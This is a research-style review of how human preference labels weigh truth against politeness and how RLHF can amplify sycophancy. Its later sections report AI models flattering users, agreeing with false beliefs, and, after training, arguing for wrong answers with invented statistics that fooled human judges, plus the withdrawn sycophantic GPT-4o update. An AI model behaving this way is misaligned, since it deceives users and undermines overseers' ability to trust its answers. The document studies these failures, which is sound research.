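Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, studied requests for personal advice, most of which have no verifiable answer. They focused on "face", a central idea in politeness research that refers to the positive self-image people try to maintain in front of others. Their framework, ELEPHANT, uses GPT-4o to detect several ways of protecting the user's face. For each one, GPT-4o's labels matched the majority of three human annotators more than 83% of the time.

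The ELEPHANT analysis applied its measures to 1,404 advice queries in preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, such as hedges and suggestions in place of instructions. They were no more likely than the rejected answers to accept the user's assumptions or to recommend only indirect action (for example, telling someone in a harmful relationship to take deep breaths). *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes these differences as small.

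Validation and indirect language mostly concern how an answer is worded, whereas the other two concern what it tells the user to believe or do. On this evidence, raters rewarded tact but not necessarily evasive advice. This is encouraging for truth, because an assistant can correct someone tactfully. But the analysis includes no measure of truth, so it can't show what raters would do when tact required a falsehood.

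### When raters score correctness themselves

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) makes truth look much more important than the earlier evidence did, which suggested it was one modest influence among many. At least three annotators scored each of 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The table shows how strongly each of the other ratings correlated with helpfulness in this dataset and in the earlier HelpSteer, with 1 being a perfect correlation.

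| Rating | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.94 means that correctness ratings account for 89% of the variation in helpfulness ratings. Verbosity accounts for less than 1%, whereas length had a strong effect in PRISM. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness mattered more in the newer dataset because nearly all of its answers were coherent, so which ones were most helpful depended on factual accuracy.

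However, these annotators were scoring perceived correctness, and the same people scored helpfulness, so someone who liked an answer may have given it high marks for both. The two scales also overlap, because an answer that leaves out part of what the user asked for can lose marks on either.

A rough calculation suggests that general impressions affected both scores. After the researchers removed unreliable data, agreement between annotators was about 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness. If the published scores average three annotators, their reliability is about 0.92 (3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79)). If the errors in the two scores were independent, the scores could not correlate more strongly than this. The actual correlation is 0.94, so the annotators' errors in judging correctness were probably correlated with their errors in judging helpfulness. However, the calculation treats the published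 agreement figures as ordinary reliabilities, which is only approximately right, and 0.94 is only slightly above 0.92.

The data are also unusually clean. Wang et al. and their contractor excluded about half of the annotations, including those where annotators strongly disagreed about an answer's helpfulness. They also left out prompts containing code because their annotators lacked the expertise to judge them. Annotators who have to score every answer's correctness presumably pay more attention to it than people casting a quick vote.

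HelpSteer2 and the studies of votes can both be right. Raters may strongly prefer answers they believe are correct, while length, confidence and polish influence what they believe. Perceived truth would then have a large weight and actual truth a much smaller one. To test this, a researcher would need raters' judgments of how accurate each answer is and independent experts' fact checks for the same pairs.

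### Politeness and morality

Sharma and colleagues included politeness, friendliness and empathy among their 23 features, but their politeness estimate is of limited use because they show it only in a plot and don't discuss it. It is at most about 6 percentage points, the maximum for any single feature. None of the 23 features measures perceived morality, and HelpSteer2 has no rating for politeness or morality.

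PRISM comes closest to measuring morality. Its participants rated whether their preferred answer was safe and whether it reflected their values. But safety isn't the same as morality, and participants didn't rate the answers they rejected, so a researcher can't calculate the differences used in the preference formula.

Turri could compare falsity with impoliteness and immorality because his participants rated all three for the same statement. A similar study of preference labels would have raters choose between two answers and then rate each for truth, politeness and morality. It would also need many pairs in which the true answer was less polite or less kind, a conflict that Turri's stories lacked.

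### Whose preferences the labels record

Some datasets contain choices made by AI judges instead of people, so a study of their labels could find a strong preference for agreement or polish that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how people and AI judges reacted to answers altered to show a particular bias. AI judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it only about half the time. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy and safety.

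AI judges can favour a feature of an answer more or less than people do. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that Reddit users tended to rate answers highly if they pointed to outside resources, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured such answers. GPT-5.1 also preferred answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did.

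Researchers can correct for some of these biases. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates which answer an AI judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. This correction raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correlation measures how closely the judge agrees with Arena voters, who also tend to favor length and formatting.

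People's ratings also differ partly for reasons other than chance. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that most disagreements between annotators came from causes such as unclear requests and different tastes in style. In PRISM, people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. A single set of weights averages over all these people, so it may describe few of them well.

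## Studies that change the rater's instructions, evidence or help

If raters choose false answers because they miss the errors, giving them sources or pointing out the errors should make their labels more accurate. If they notice the errors and tolerate them, such help will change little, but telling them to put truth first might change a lot. Developers have tried both giving help and changing the instructions, mostly to get better labels rather than to find out what raters value.

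### What Anthropic and OpenAI told their raters

The Anthropic labels that Sharma and colleagues analysed came from crowd-workers who chatted with a model and picked one of two responses at each turn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the workers had to choose the "more helpful and honest" response. Anthropic largely let them decide what "helpful" meant but was firmer about honesty. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" and, in its longer instructions, asked them to fact-check specific claims and warned, "Be very careful not to reward the AI for telling you something false!"

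The longer instructions also included examples. In one, a user asks an assistant with no internet access what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost. The assistant should not invent a price of $317. Saying only that it can't search the internet is good, and adding a rough estimate and a suggestion to use a search engine is better. Anthropic thus asked its workers to reward admissions of ignorance, which people in real conversations tend to rate lower.

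The workers don't seem to have followed all of these instructions. Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking, and they report that workers often preferred responses containing broken links, which they could have checked by clicking. Every worker had some instruction to be honest, so we can't tell how much worse the labels would have been without one. Anthropic also selected its regular workers mainly for the quality of their writing, not for the accuracy of their choices, and at one stage about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

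For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had about 40 contractors label answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models, "since this is what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues explain that doing the same in training would have meant difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request.

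The evaluation instructions define a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should say that she didn't, not that the matter is unclear. The instructions also cover conflicts between criteria: "For most tasks, being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful." A rater should favour the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a "high stakes domain" such as medical or legal advice.

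The two sets of priorities could easily produce opposite labels for the teacher and the Great Wall. A contractor who put helpfulness first might well choose the friendly reply for its classroom activities. One who followed the evaluation rules would have to decide whether agreeing with the teacher about the Wall was only a slight falsehood. Calling it slight seems hard to defend when she plans to open the lesson with the Wall, but a contractor who considered it harmless trivia could still pick the friendly reply without breaking the rules.

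A training label from this project may therefore favor a false answer that the contractor would have rejected if free to choose. How often this happened is unknown, because OpenAI changed the priorities between stages of the work. To measure the instruction's effect, OpenAI would have had to give each version to a random half of the contractors and have both halves judge the same answers.

### Planted errors, time and expertise

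Planting errors in answers lets researchers compare ratings with a known truth. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers took pairs of long factual answers and put one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, into one answer of each pair. They tried to keep the style the same, and they corrected any obvious errors in the other answer. Excluding ties, three annotators preferred the more accurate answer 76.83% of the time on average.

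This rate of about 77% is well above the 50% that guessing would produce, so errors probably did make annotators less likely to choose an answer. But annotators could still have missed many errors. If they always chose the accurate answer when they spotted an error, and otherwise picked at random, they would have spotted errors in about 54% of these comparisons (0.54 + 0.46 / 2 ≈ 0.77). The rate would be the same if they had spotted more errors but disregarded some of them.

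Raters might do better with more time, but those who take longer aren't necessarily more careful. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse tracking to record what annotators read before choosing between two answers. They reread an answer in about half of the trials, usually the one they went on to choose, and seldom returned to the user's message. Agreement between annotators was higher when they reread and lower when they spent longer reading, probably because difficult pairs took longer and also divided people. The study didn't randomly give some annotators more time, so it can't show what extra time would do, and annotators can agree on a wrong answer.

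Raters may miss errors even when they have plenty of time and relevant experience. For the OpenAI study *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) hired contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to look for bugs in code. The contractors could run the code and look things up, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example, but they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than AI systems did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors writing fewer comments, then to their not knowing particular software libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

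Expertise affects judgements of tone too. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how experts and crowd-workers judged replies to people in difficulty. In 48% of the conversations where the experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowd-worker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. Such disagreement is easier to find when one crowd-worker is enough, but the result suggests that crowd-workers can mistake a reply that only sounds kind for a kind one, much as they mistake confident writing for accuracy.

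### Evidence, verdicts and critiques

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared different kinds of help for raters. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, which high-quality raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate, and asked people recruited online to check them. People working alone with access to the internet judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% correctly.

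The AI did much worse on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, getting only 60.5% right. The researchers gave separate groups different parts of its output to help with these, and compared them with a group that had no help:

| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear gain | No clear change | No clear change |
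| Search results and quoted evidence | Rose from 69.3% to 73.3% | Better | No clear change |
| The AI's verdict only | No clear gain | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | No clear gain | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No clear gain | No clear change | No clear change |

Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that clearly improved accuracy overall. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when the AI was right, but they tended to follow it when it was wrong. An assistant trained on these raters' labels would learn to give answers the AI fact-checker would approve, including where the fact-checker was mistaken.

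The gain of four percentage points is modest, and raters with evidence still got more than a quarter of these sentences wrong. Combining several people's judgements raised accuracy more. In a follow-up where everyone saw the evidence, single raters judged 75.1% of the difficult sentences correctly, while majority votes were correct on 84.5%.

In a later round, people from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help, and evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult ones. Showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made their judgments significantly less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement in unaided accuracy to practice. But raters also worked more slowly in that round, averaging 13 sentences an hour compared with about 25 in the first, which may explain some of the improvement.

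These participants judged whether sentences were accurate, not which answer they preferred. The experiments show that help can reduce missed errors, but they don't show whether a rater who finds an error will vote against the answer.

The OpenAI study comes closer to answering that. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write comments on problems in an answer, and tried it on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks didn't involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a reviewer looked at the answer together with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who looked at "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

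The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% comes from a separate set that it hadn't selected, so the comparison doesn't show that critiques quadrupled the number of faults people caught. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of all the answers, including every answer that a second rater would have marked down anyway, the rate among flagged answers would be 24% (6 / 25) even if the critiques didn't help reviewers find faults. I doubt that this extreme case is what happened, but a fair test would have shown the critiques to a random half of the reviewers of the flagged answers.

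McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques from their model, CriticGPT, identified more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. Contractors who could delete or add to CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer imaginary problems than CriticGPT's. The researchers assumed that better reviews would lead to better assistants. Testing this would have required training one assistant with critiques and another without them, which was too expensive.

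### Scoring truth separately

A developer can collect a separate judgement of truth rather than rely on a general preference to reflect it. Bai and colleagues thought that methods other than pure human feedback might be better at making models honest. One difficulty with separate judgements is that a rater who scores both correctness and helpfulness may let one impression decide both scores, as HelpSteer2 illustrates.

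Splitting the answer into claims makes this less likely. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators read each answer and labelled its claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They recorded the web page and passage behind each judgement, and separately rated how important each claim was. When two more people relabelled 50 of the claims using the same passages, all three sets of labels agreed on the truth of 94% of them. This agreement shows that people can tell whether a passage supports a claim, but it is weaker evidence that the claim is true, because everyone relied on the same source.

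Another method is to show raters the right answer. In a human check for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators with science or engineering degrees saw a reference answer next to two anonymous responses. They had to put correctness first and could consider politeness, fluency, length and formatting only when the responses were otherwise tied. They could also declare a tie or reject both. In the CriticGPT study, raters who had a description of the known bug agreed more about which critique was best.

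These rules require raters to put truth before politeness. The resulting labels are more useful for training a truthful assistant, but they can't show whether raters would have put truth first without the instruction.

Separate truth scores also have trouble with disputed claims. In the claim-by-claim study, annotators could set subjective opinions aside as "Unevaluable", so an assistant would neither gain nor lose by asserting them. Jain and colleagues let raters mark a sentence "Disputed" or "Unsupported" but counted both as inaccurate. An assistant trained on those scores would learn to avoid controversial statements, even well-argued ones.

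Evans and colleagues worry about who decides such cases. Every method of judging truth makes mistakes, and a single official one could fall under political control or stop anyone from correcting its mistakes. They therefore favour rules against flagrant untruths over rules that make all AI systems agree, and they don't want truth judgements to depend heavily on precedent. A wrong reference answer creates the same problem on a small scale, because careful raters will reproduce its error in every label.

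Advice is even harder to judge, because a rater can't look up whether the teacher should drop her opening or turn it into a lesson about myths. In *Position*, a paper arguing against training AI systems on aggregated preferences, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose judging advice by its results, such as whether a business survived or a relationship recovered. But someone has to choose which result counts, and that result may take years to appear. They also point out that scoring advice purely by results would reward useful lies, since a patient may be more likely to keep taking a treatment after hearing its benefits exaggerated.

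Finally, an answer can mislead without containing a false claim. An assistant could tell the teacher that people were saying the Wall was visible from the Moon long before anyone had been there. A fact-checker would have to mark this true statement as supported, but the teacher, who had asked about her lesson, would probably take it as a yes. OpenAI's evaluation instructions cover this case because they define truthfulness as not misleading the user. But to apply them, the rater has to judge the whole reply in context, which splitting it into claims was meant to avoid.

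### What people say they want and what they choose

Kazeev and Phan argue that honesty is among the qualities users say they value most in AI, but that users reward the opposite in particular exchanges. The PRISM survey, in which people gave great importance to factual answers, supports the first half of this. (Being factual isn't quite the same as being honest, as the next part explains.)

The second half is less certain. If a rater asks for honesty and then picks a falsehood she believes, she has failed to get what she wanted but hasn't gone against her stated wishes. Sharma's crowd-workers also tended to prefer well-explained corrections to convincing falsehoods. Kazeev and Phan cite research showing that false stories spread faster than true ones on social media because people choose to share them, but people can enjoy a surprising story without wanting an assistant to make one up. Researchers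 could look for a real conflict by running the experiment suggested earlier, in which half of the raters learn the relevant fact before choosing, and also asking raters how much they value honesty.

A general question about honesty probably doesn't bring hard cases to mind either. The people in Levine's studies who accepted lies about problems that couldn't be fixed might well have said in a survey that honesty was very important to them, because they would have been thinking of cases where the truth was useful.

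One could instead ask people what they would prefer if a belief of theirs turned out to be false. The teacher might enjoy hearing that she is right about the Wall, but she would presumably say that if she were wrong, she'd want to know before Monday. Kazeev and Phan consider this only a partial improvement on ordinary ratings, because it still makes accuracy depend on what people prefer. Their objection is fair if the aim is to train an accurate assistant, but this question seems to be the right one for finding out what people value.

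### Honest as sincere, or honest as accurate

Anthropic asked its workers to choose the more "honest" response, but people use this word in at least two ways. *From Alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts in communications* (Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes belief-speaking, which is saying what one thinks and feels regardless of accuracy, from truth-seeking, which is looking for accurate information and updating one's beliefs accordingly. The paper mentions polls in which about 75% of Republicans called Donald Trump honest, although fact-checkers at the *Washington Post* had counted more than 30,000 false or misleading statements by him as president. Respondents who took "honest" to mean "he says what he thinks" could call him honest and still accept that count.

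Lasser and colleagues studied about 4.5 million tweets by members of the US Congress from 2011 to 2022. They made a list of 37 words for each of two kinds of honesty, belief-speaking and truth-seeking, using only words that ordinary people had rated as clearly more typical of one kind than the other. They then measured how closely each tweet resembled each list. Both kinds of language became more common in both parties. Among Republicans, a 10% increase in belief-speaking went with a drop of 12.8 points, on a 100-point scale, in the trustworthiness of the websites they linked to. There was no such relationship among Democrats. In both parties, more truth-seeking language went with links to more trustworthy websites.

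The method measures vocabulary, so it can't be used to distinguish sincere politicians from those who have learned to sound sincere. It also provides no direct evidence about AI. But it shows that people can sound honest in the first sense without being accurate, which matters if raters use "honest" that way.

The two conceptions correspond roughly to the rules for assertion in the first section. The mere-belief rule requires belief-speaking. Truth-seeking is closer to the justified-belief rule than to the truth rule, because someone can look hard for the truth and still be wrong. Francesca, in the stolen meteorite example, was honest in both senses, but a rater who took "honest" to mean "accurate" would mark her down.

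Anthropic's examples for its workers mix these meanings. One unacceptable answer to a question about introducing a dog to a cat contains a made-up statistic, which is an error of fact. In another, the assistant says it has just consulted its son, who is good with animals. The advice that follows is reasonable, but the answer is unacceptable because the assistant pretends to be someone with a son.

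Raters can't easily judge an AI system's sincerity, since they see only its words. Ouyang and colleagues similarly couldn't tell what their model believed, so they measured whether its statements were true instead of whether it was honest. Raters who can't check whether a statement is true may rely on signs of sincerity in people, such as warmth or admitting doubt, which a model can produce whatever its internal state. To find out what raters mean by "honest", researchers could show them answers like Francesca's and Baba's, tell them what evidence the assistant had, and ask which answers were honest.

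### Rules written by developers

A developer can also decide the matter itself and write it down. Kazeev and Phan want honesty to be a constraint, so that no amount of approval or benefit can justify a lie. Under their proposal, an assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. When the truth is unwelcome, it may choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor would. The preference formula would need no weight for honesty, because dishonest answers would be excluded before the scores are added up.

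Developers' published rules partly do this. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models forbids even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present, but allows Claude to be tactful in what it emphasises. For example, if someone asks whether they could have prevented a pet's death, Claude can point out that things are clearer in hindsight, without claiming that nothing could have been done. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI told the assistant not to flatter users or always agree with them, and to keep the facts in its answer the same however the user phrased the question.

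Anthropic's rule on white lies is stricter than the standard most people apply to each other. Levine's participants approved of some lies told out of kindness, and many people approved of the robot carer's lie about the husband. Raters who shared these views and chose by their own standards would sometimes reward lies that Anthropic's constitution forbids. A stricter rule for an assistant is still defensible, because it talks to a great many people and even kind lies can make a speaker less believable.

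A rule against lying doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. Kazeev and Phan define a dishonest output partly as one that the system's own probabilities indicate is false. An assistant that learned the Great Wall myth in training and gave it a high probability could repeat it to the teacher without being dishonest in this sense. They therefore list factual accuracy as a separate constraint, to be tested against outside measures such as forecasting scores rather than raters' approval.

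## What models trained on ratings reveal about the ratings

If raters reward flattering falsehoods, an assistant trained on their choices should become more sycophantic. But a sycophantic assistant doesn't show that its raters cared little about truth, because training can turn a slight preference in the labels into something the assistant does almost every time, and some of its behaviour doesn't come from the labels at all.

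### How training magnifies a preference

In preference training, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, which grows as the assistant's answers become less like those of the starting model (the assistant as it was before this stage). The penalty discourages strange answers that happen to score well. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out what happens if training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty. For two answers A and B with rewards r_A and r_B, the result is:

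$$\frac{P_{\text{trained}}(A)}{P_{\text{trained}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{start}}(A)}{P_{\text{start}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Here β is the penalty weight, which sets how heavily departures from the starting model are penalized. At the best balance, moving a little more probability from B to A raises the penalty as much as it raises the reward. This increase in the penalty depends on the logarithm of how far the probabilities have already moved, so solving for the probabilities produces an exponential.

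Suppose that in the teacher's case raters choose the friendly falsehood over the curt correction 57% of the time. The usual preference formula then gives the falsehood a reward 0.3 higher than the correction, since 1/(1 + e^−0.3) ≈ 0.57. If the starting model was equally likely to give either reply and the penalty weight is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the falsehood by e^3, or about 20. The assistant will then give the false reply about 95% of the time, although raters chose the correction 43% of the time.

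The table shows how often the trained assistant would give the false reply, for different penalty weights and starting models:

| Penalty weight | Starting model gave it 50% of the time | 10% of the time | 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 13% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 69% | 17% |

All nine figures follow from the same labels. Inferring raters' preferences from a trained model is just as uncertain. If an assistant's odds of asserting a falsehood rose from even to 20 to 1, its raters could have chosen the falsehood 95% of the time, if the penalty weight was 1, or only 51.5% of the time, if it was 0.02. Xiao and colleagues point out that with no penalty at all, a preference of 51% to 49% would lead the model to give only the majority's answer. They mainly object that the starting model's leanings survive training even when the reward model represents people's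 preferences perfectly.

Developers may also repeat the process, using the trained assistant as the new starting model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, *k* rounds with a penalty weight of β have the same effect as one round with a weight of β/*k*. Three rounds at 0.3 would therefore turn even odds into 20 to 1. The paper's experiments matched the theory on the reward model's scores, but repeated rounds led to significantly higher true reward than a single round with a lower penalty, which the theory can't explain.

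The formula assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly and that training reaches the best balance. In practice, developers have limited labels and may stop training early. The result also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty weight. The 20 to 1 figure therefore illustrates how strong the effect can be and isn't a prediction for any real assistant.

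### The most appealing flattery

When only two replies are possible, training at least moves the assistant toward the one raters preferred. When there are many, it may not. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) compares all the replies that agree with a user's false belief with all those that don't. It shows that the result of strong training depends heavily on the highest-scoring replies of each kind, so a few very appealing falsehoods can affect that result more than the average falsehood does.

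In an invented example, every correction has a reward of 0.5. Nine in ten friendly falsehoods have a reward of 0, and the rest, which are unusually charming, have a reward of 1. Raters would choose the correction over the falsehood about 60% of the time. With a penalty weight of 1, training would reduce the share of false replies from 50% to 42%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it would raise that share to about 94%, and nearly all the false replies would be charming. The assistant would become much more sycophantic even though raters mostly preferred the corrections.

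The example depends on the corrections being equally appealing. If some corrections were charming, strong training would favour those too. Real raters also rarely see the most charming falsehoods a model could produce, so the reward model has to extrapolate from their ratings of other answers.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the share was slightly higher when the user had challenged the model's answer.

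They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward score. Choosing from more replies made the selected one more likely to agree with the mistake on questions where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less likely to on the others. This test is partly circular, because they used reward scores both to sort the questions and to choose the replies, but a different model had written the replies used for sorting.

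Shapira and colleagues treat a reward that favours agreement as evidence that raters favour it too. This inference holds in their theory, which assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can fit them. It is less secure for the reward models they tested, which may have learned to favour agreement where the raters didn't.

### Answers that look right

Few experiments have compared people's ratings with the truth both before and after training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did so with two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. People with relevant experience then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

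For the passages, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. They meant this to imitate the quick checks people had made in a pilot study.

| | Passages, Arena votes | Passages, judgements of arguments | Programs |
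|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of answers people approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases, so the higher approval came mostly from more convincing mistakes. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more persuasive evidence. In one example, a model supported its wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, and the person judging it cited them as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read but still passed the tests people wrote for them. People checking the trained model's programs spent slightly longer on each one, so laziness doesn't explain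 their extra mistakes.

These raters were trying to decide what was true and had a financial incentive to get it right. When they approved a wrong answer, they had almost certainly missed the error rather than chosen to tolerate it. Training therefore made the models better at producing answers that raters *believed* were true, which could happen even if the raters cared only about truth.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Accuracy improved, and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the main problem was the difference between the training reward and the truth, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But only the passage experiments used rewards learned from people, and all the models had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. The passage task was also hard to judge in three minutes.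 People's verdicts were only slightly better than guessing even before the models were trained, and became worse than guessing with one of the rewards.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users encountered a similar problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

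OpenAI combines several reward signals when it trains a model. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

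A modest change in the mixture can have a large effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than agreement, while the thumbs score agreement 0.5 higher. If the primary signal counts for 80% and the thumbs for 20%, the correction comes out ahead by 0.14. If each counts for half, agreement comes out ahead by 0.10. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and even starting odds, that change would raise the assistant's rate of agreement from 20% to 73%, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

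OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions. After the release, it monitored usage and feedback for two days and concluded that the update had been a mistake. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

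This is fairly good evidence that a model can please users and still be too sycophantic by its developer's standards. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison that removed only those ratings. A thumbs-up also doesn't record whether the user noticed that the answer was flattering or wrong.

Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down are judging replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that labels collected this way produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to see a correction as an error. But Anthropic's crowd-workers also judged replies to their own messages, and they showed little preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, so writing the message can't be the only thing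 that matters. The crowd-workers may have cared less about those conversations than ChatGPT users care about their own problems.

### Warmth without ratings

A model can become more sycophantic without learning from anyone's preferences. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had AI replies from real conversations with people rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, using no raters or reward model.

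The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 percentage points |
| A statement that the stakes were high or low | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

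The two averages of 7.4 points fall below the paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points, and the other three are near the bottom of it. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model on one test, so the training hadn't simply made them less capable. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so extra training by itself probably didn't cause the warm models' additional errors.

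Ibrahim and colleagues had predicted this result from the way people write. Warm writers often avoid contradicting someone who might be hurt, so a model that learns to imitate warm writing may learn to avoid contradiction too. The rewriting may also have softened some of the corrections, which would have given the models examples of evasion to imitate. It was meant to preserve the content, but it is hard to make a blunt correction much warmer without making it at least a little vaguer.

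In either case, raters could make an assistant more sycophantic without ever rewarding a falsehood. Suppose they always chose the more accurate answer, and chose the warmer one when both were equally accurate. The assistant would learn to be warmer, and might become less willing to correct people as a side effect. The preference for accuracy should counteract this, but perhaps not fully, especially on topics the labels rarely cover. Preference data in which raters choose a tactful correction over a tactful falsehood would help.

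### The starting model and the reward model

Murthy and colleagues used the mathematical model of polite speech to try to separate the effect of the labels from that of the starting model. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, they gave AI models the stories that Yoon and colleagues had used with people. They used the comments each model chose to estimate how much weight it gave to informing the listener, pleasing her, and appearing to care about both. They repeated this at regular intervals during preference training.

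Researchers trained two open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, separately on two sets of preference labels. UltraFeedback contains AI-generated judgements meant to reward truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. The other set contains judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness by Anthropic's crowd-workers. Both models gave more weight to informing the listener after training on UltraFeedback, and more weight to pleasing the listener after training on Anthropic's labels. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training.

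The labels therefore had an effect in the expected direction, but the starting model seemed to matter more. Qwen gave more weight to informing than Llama did with either set of labels, and training didn't bring the two together. Someone comparing a Qwen model trained on one set of labels with a Llama model trained on the other could easily mistake a difference between the starting models for a difference between the raters.

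The experiment may understate the effect of the labels. Murthy and colleagues used two training methods. When they trained models directly on the labels, the two datasets produced clearer differences in how much weight the models gave to pleasing. The other method uses a reward model, and they used the same ready-made one with both datasets. Its developers had trained it partly on each dataset, so it would have made the results more alike. Every model had also first learned to imitate the preferred answers from its dataset, so preference training did not produce all of the difference.

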